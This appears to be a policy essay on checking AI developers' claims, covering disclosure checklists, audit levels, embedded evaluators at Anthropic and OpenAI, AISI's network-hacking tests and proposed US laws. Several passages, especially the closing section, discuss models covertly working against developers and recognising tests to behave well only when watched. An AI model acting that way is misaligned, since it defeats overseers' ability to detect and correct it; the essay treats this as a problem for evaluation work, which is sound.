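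A later review found misleading wording in one of Anthropic's public statements. In August 2026 the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was accurate, but only someone who had read both versions could have known how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

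### What a claim should carry

The cases so far suggest a short list of facts that a developer should publish beside any important claim about a model, whether the claim is about usefulness or danger:

- the exact version tested, and whether customers can use it
- the prompts, tools and agent software
- the computing budget
- the number of attempts, and how the developer turned them into one score
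- the checks it ran for leaked answers, and what they found
- who paid for the test, and who could see the questions beforehand
- what result would have led the developer to the opposite conclusion

Stein-Perlman objected most to the absence of the last item. For example, a developer could announce before a trial that it will treat a model as dangerous if novices using it complete twice as many steps of a harmless substitute task as novices without it. Readers could then see how close the result came, and the developer couldn't change the threshold afterwards. But the threshold must also be reasonable, and Stein-Perlman considered at least two of Anthropic's absurd.

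Academic researchers often leave out the same facts. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full stated when the researchers ran their tests. Among papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, 21.2% said whether reasoning was switched on. Yet about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

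These omissions usually make AI look weaker than it is. The typical paper tested a model well behind the best one available at the time. The gap was about a third larger than the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Small handicaps can also compound. If nine settings each preserve 95% of a model's ability, and their effects are independent, the test captures 63% of it (0.95^9). At 90% each, it captures 39%. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any tests, so they can't say which papers' conclusions would change. But a paper that tests a cheap older model and reports that AI fails at diagnosis gives an official who reads it one more reason to doubt a developer's warning about a new model.

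Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for reporting how researchers configured and tested a model. They want journals to enforce it and funders to make grants conditional on it. They acknowledge that a checklist can show only whether authors reported something.

A rule limited to public benchmarks would also miss the tests that companies rely on most. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five people who build safety benchmarks. Those working in industry said their companies based decisions on internal attack exercises, user logs and feedback, not published benchmarks. One interviewee thought companies often published safety benchmarks for publicity. Five interviews can't establish how common these practices are, but they suggest that officials should also ask for the internal tests.

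### Four levels of assurance

Under disclosure rules, developers still describe their own work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims, much as accountants audit a company's books. Besides individual models, auditors would examine the company as a whole, including how it uses AI internally, protects its models from theft and makes safety decisions.

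The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits by how much confidence they deserve. At AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the best existing practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. AAL-2 requires auditors to see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at the organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for advanced AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At AAL-3 auditors would assume still less, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any significant deception by the company.

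Depending on the level, auditors might need to interview staff and see a model's internal workings, its training records, how the company allocates computing power, and records of the company's decisions. The company could show the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on its premises and under strict confidentiality. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding held, and the finding would lapse when those conditions changed. For instance, an audit of Mythos Preview as Anthropic first built it should not have counted as an audit of the stronger version that partners received.

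Several contributors worked for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would gain work if developers adopted the proposal. But it would also require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, observe a waiting period when moving to or from industry, and answer to an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke their accreditation.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The Hugging Face attack had strengthened the case for such access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

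Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team internal access. Six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and use of internal tools. Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. However, it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

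According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's first large report from Anthropic, which was redacted, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

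METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers knew where they had to trust its judgment. Anthropic had not given anyone outside the company a similar role in its espionage report.

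OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations:

| Assessor | Main task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
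| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The terms are narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff have six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models and selected internal tests. They may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and also approves which staff take part. Transluce may report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

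OpenAI can redact confidential information from the assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication. Constantin (2026) had already reported in September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. Delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit. It is harder to justify when assessors find that the company has misdescribed its test results, because readers may rely on that description in the meantime.

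Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so OpenAI in effect has a veto over those results. By Apollo's argument, problems may start with these models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report, so somebody above the company's managers will at least see the findings.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not of findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything that rests on a conversation with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may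 say so.

Critics told NPR that this was far from what Altman had promised. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards existed yet for this kind of work, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the programme fell short of the pledge.

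### Three dismissals

Rules about who may talk to an evaluator matter more if employees fear the consequences. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

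The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside groups investigating the Hugging Face attack. He said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI said about the dismissals, and how it said it, had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

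Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to inform an evaluator might still share material that company rules protect, and a company might enforce those rules more strictly when it doesn't welcome the conversation. Outsiders can't tell which happened without seeing the messages or OpenAI's investigation. Either way, other employees have reason to be careful with evaluators, who are then less likely to hear about problems they didn't know to ask about. Written protection for staff who answer evaluators' questions would help if it specified what they may share.

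### A danger rating that outsiders confirmed

Government testers can check some of a company's most important claims without working inside the company. OpenAI had rated the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" under its own safety rules. On 1 December 2026 AISI, the British institute that had tested Mythos Preview, reported results that it said supported the rating.

Both models took over AISI's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The network was hardened and AISI hadn't deliberately planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, so the test probably wasn't too easy. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

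AISI tested the models with their safeguards off, on a network that nobody was defending. A set-up error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The results are therefore better evidence of what the models can do once they have a foothold in a network than of whether they could break into a well-defended company from outside. They provide little evidence of what ordinary customers could do with the safeguards on.

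Even with those limits, an official who distrusts OpenAI has much less reason to suspect exaggeration here, because AISI, which has nothing to sell, reached a similar conclusion in tests on a network it had built itself. AISI's findings were also made public without the attack instructions, which shows that a tester can support a warning without helping attackers.

### Bills that would require testing

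California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but it doesn't require outside tests. By early December, members of Congress had made three major proposals that would go further, according to the publication Transformer. None is law. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

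Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, as revised, sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

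The SAFE AI Act comes closest to fixing the weakness in the voluntary arrangements, since a developer could not withdraw a government evaluator's access at will. The MONITOR Act could create a new problem, because a company that needs approval to release a model has a stronger incentive to make it look harmless in tests. The regulator would have to run its own tests or check how hard the developer had tried to find harmful capabilities.

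### Which remedy would have caught what

"Yes" in this table means the remedy would probably have exposed or settled the problem before many people relied on the claim. "If in scope" means assessors inside the company could have found the problem, but only if their agreement covered that kind of claim. Some of these judgments could reasonably have gone the other way.

| Case | Version and settings disclosed | Held-out test | Fixed test suite | Checkable evidence | Embedded assessors |
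|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4's leaderboard score | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | If in scope |
| SWE-bench Verified scores | No | Yes | No | Partly | If in scope |
| DeepSeek V4's choice of benchmarks | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Google's Gemini film | Yes | No | No | Yes | If in scope |
| Cognition's Devin film | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | If in scope |
| Tesla's self-driving film | Yes | No | No | Yes | If in scope |
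| o3's FrontierMath record | Yes | Yes | No | No | If in scope |
| GPT-5's ten Erdős "solutions" | No | No | No | Yes | If in scope |
| Anthropic's espionage report | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| The 80% ransomware figure | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| The Mythos Preview warning | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |

Disclosing the version and settings would have taken almost no effort and dealt with five of the eleven cases, but only if the developer had put the facts next to the claim. Meta and Google both disclosed some information, but in a form that many people missed.

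The only clear remedy for DeepSeek's favourable choice of benchmarks is a set of benchmarks fixed in advance, like the one CAISI committed to. Assessors in the company's offices would probably have found nothing hidden.

Held-out tests are the best answer to leaked questions, but they can measure the wrong thing without outsiders being able to tell. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six developers, 51 groups of customers and, eventually, 13 benchmarks. In the simulation, making the benchmarks private narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most of them but widened it on a few. The paper presents this as a hypothesis to test because the simulation depends on simplified assumptions about what customers need. The result is still a good reason to publish what a private test covers, even if the questions stay secret.

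Checkable evidence is useful even when a claim has no score to reproduce. A search for earlier papers would have been enough to check the Erdős claim, though a Lean proof would not. Published indicators would have helped defenders use the espionage report, but would not have shown how much of the work Claude had done. An assessor with access to Anthropic's records could have recalculated that share, reported as 80 to 90%, but perhaps could not have confirmed that the Chinese state was responsible.

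Inside access would have helped most with Mythos Preview. In April Anthropic couldn't safely publish details of unfixed flaws, and AISI's tests didn't cover the claim that there were thousands of them. An evaluator inside the company could have had specialists rate a random sample of the findings. Anthropic's contractors never saw such a sample.

### Objections to outside testing

The embedded evaluators may not be independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. An accountant with strong social ties to people at a client company might have to give up the audit. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its employees have such ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those people.

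METR publicly contradicted Anthropic over the early-warning threshold and disclosed how much the company had redacted. An evaluator that merely repeated the company's views would probably have done neither. But an organisation that needs to be invited back may still soften its criticism in ways readers can't see, so even evaluators with a good record need access that a developer can't withdraw.

Taking money from developers can also compromise evaluators' independence. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI beyond computing power, equipment and workspace. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, and he compares its role to contract work. Evaluators that refuse payment depend on donors, who may not fund enough of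 them. A levy on all large developers, distributed by a public body, would avoid both problems.

The cost depends on how much testing officials want. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took about half a year of one person's work, and AISI's successful attacks cost a few hundred dollars each to run, not counting the network or the staff. Permanent coverage is much more expensive. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, or about $400 million a year between them. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, which could bias its evaluations.

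Evaluators need skill as well as access and money. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, EconoTimes reported. Fifteen confidential interviews are valuable, but another team can't repeat them the way it can rerun a benchmark.

Some findings are too dangerous to publish. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* provides for giving a developer advance notice of a serious flaw when that is likely to reduce harm, but reserves the right to publish research on how models behave. Secrets that are both commercially valuable and relevant to safety, like those in METR's report on Anthropic, are harder to handle. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators, and a redacted version to the public. Regulators are the better safeguard, because a board has a duty to the organisation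 under examination.

The most serious technical objection is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call such behaviour a major challenge to safety testing in practice, in a statement of research priorities that more than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped write. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. Testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.2% of tests. In 500 independent tests, they have a 37% chance of seeing none at all (0.998^500), and they need about 1,500 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They would need about 150 if the model never recognised tests, and no number would be enough if it always did.

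A model's recognition that it is being tested affects tests of behaviour most, because a model that breaks into a simulated network has the ability whether or not it recognised the test. Readers cannot tell from a published score whether a model that failed or behaved well was holding back. Evaluators with deeper access can read the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test, compare versions from different stages of training, and search records of its ordinary work inside the company. Apollo plans to look for misbehaviour in that internal work at OpenAI, where the model has less reason to suspect a test.
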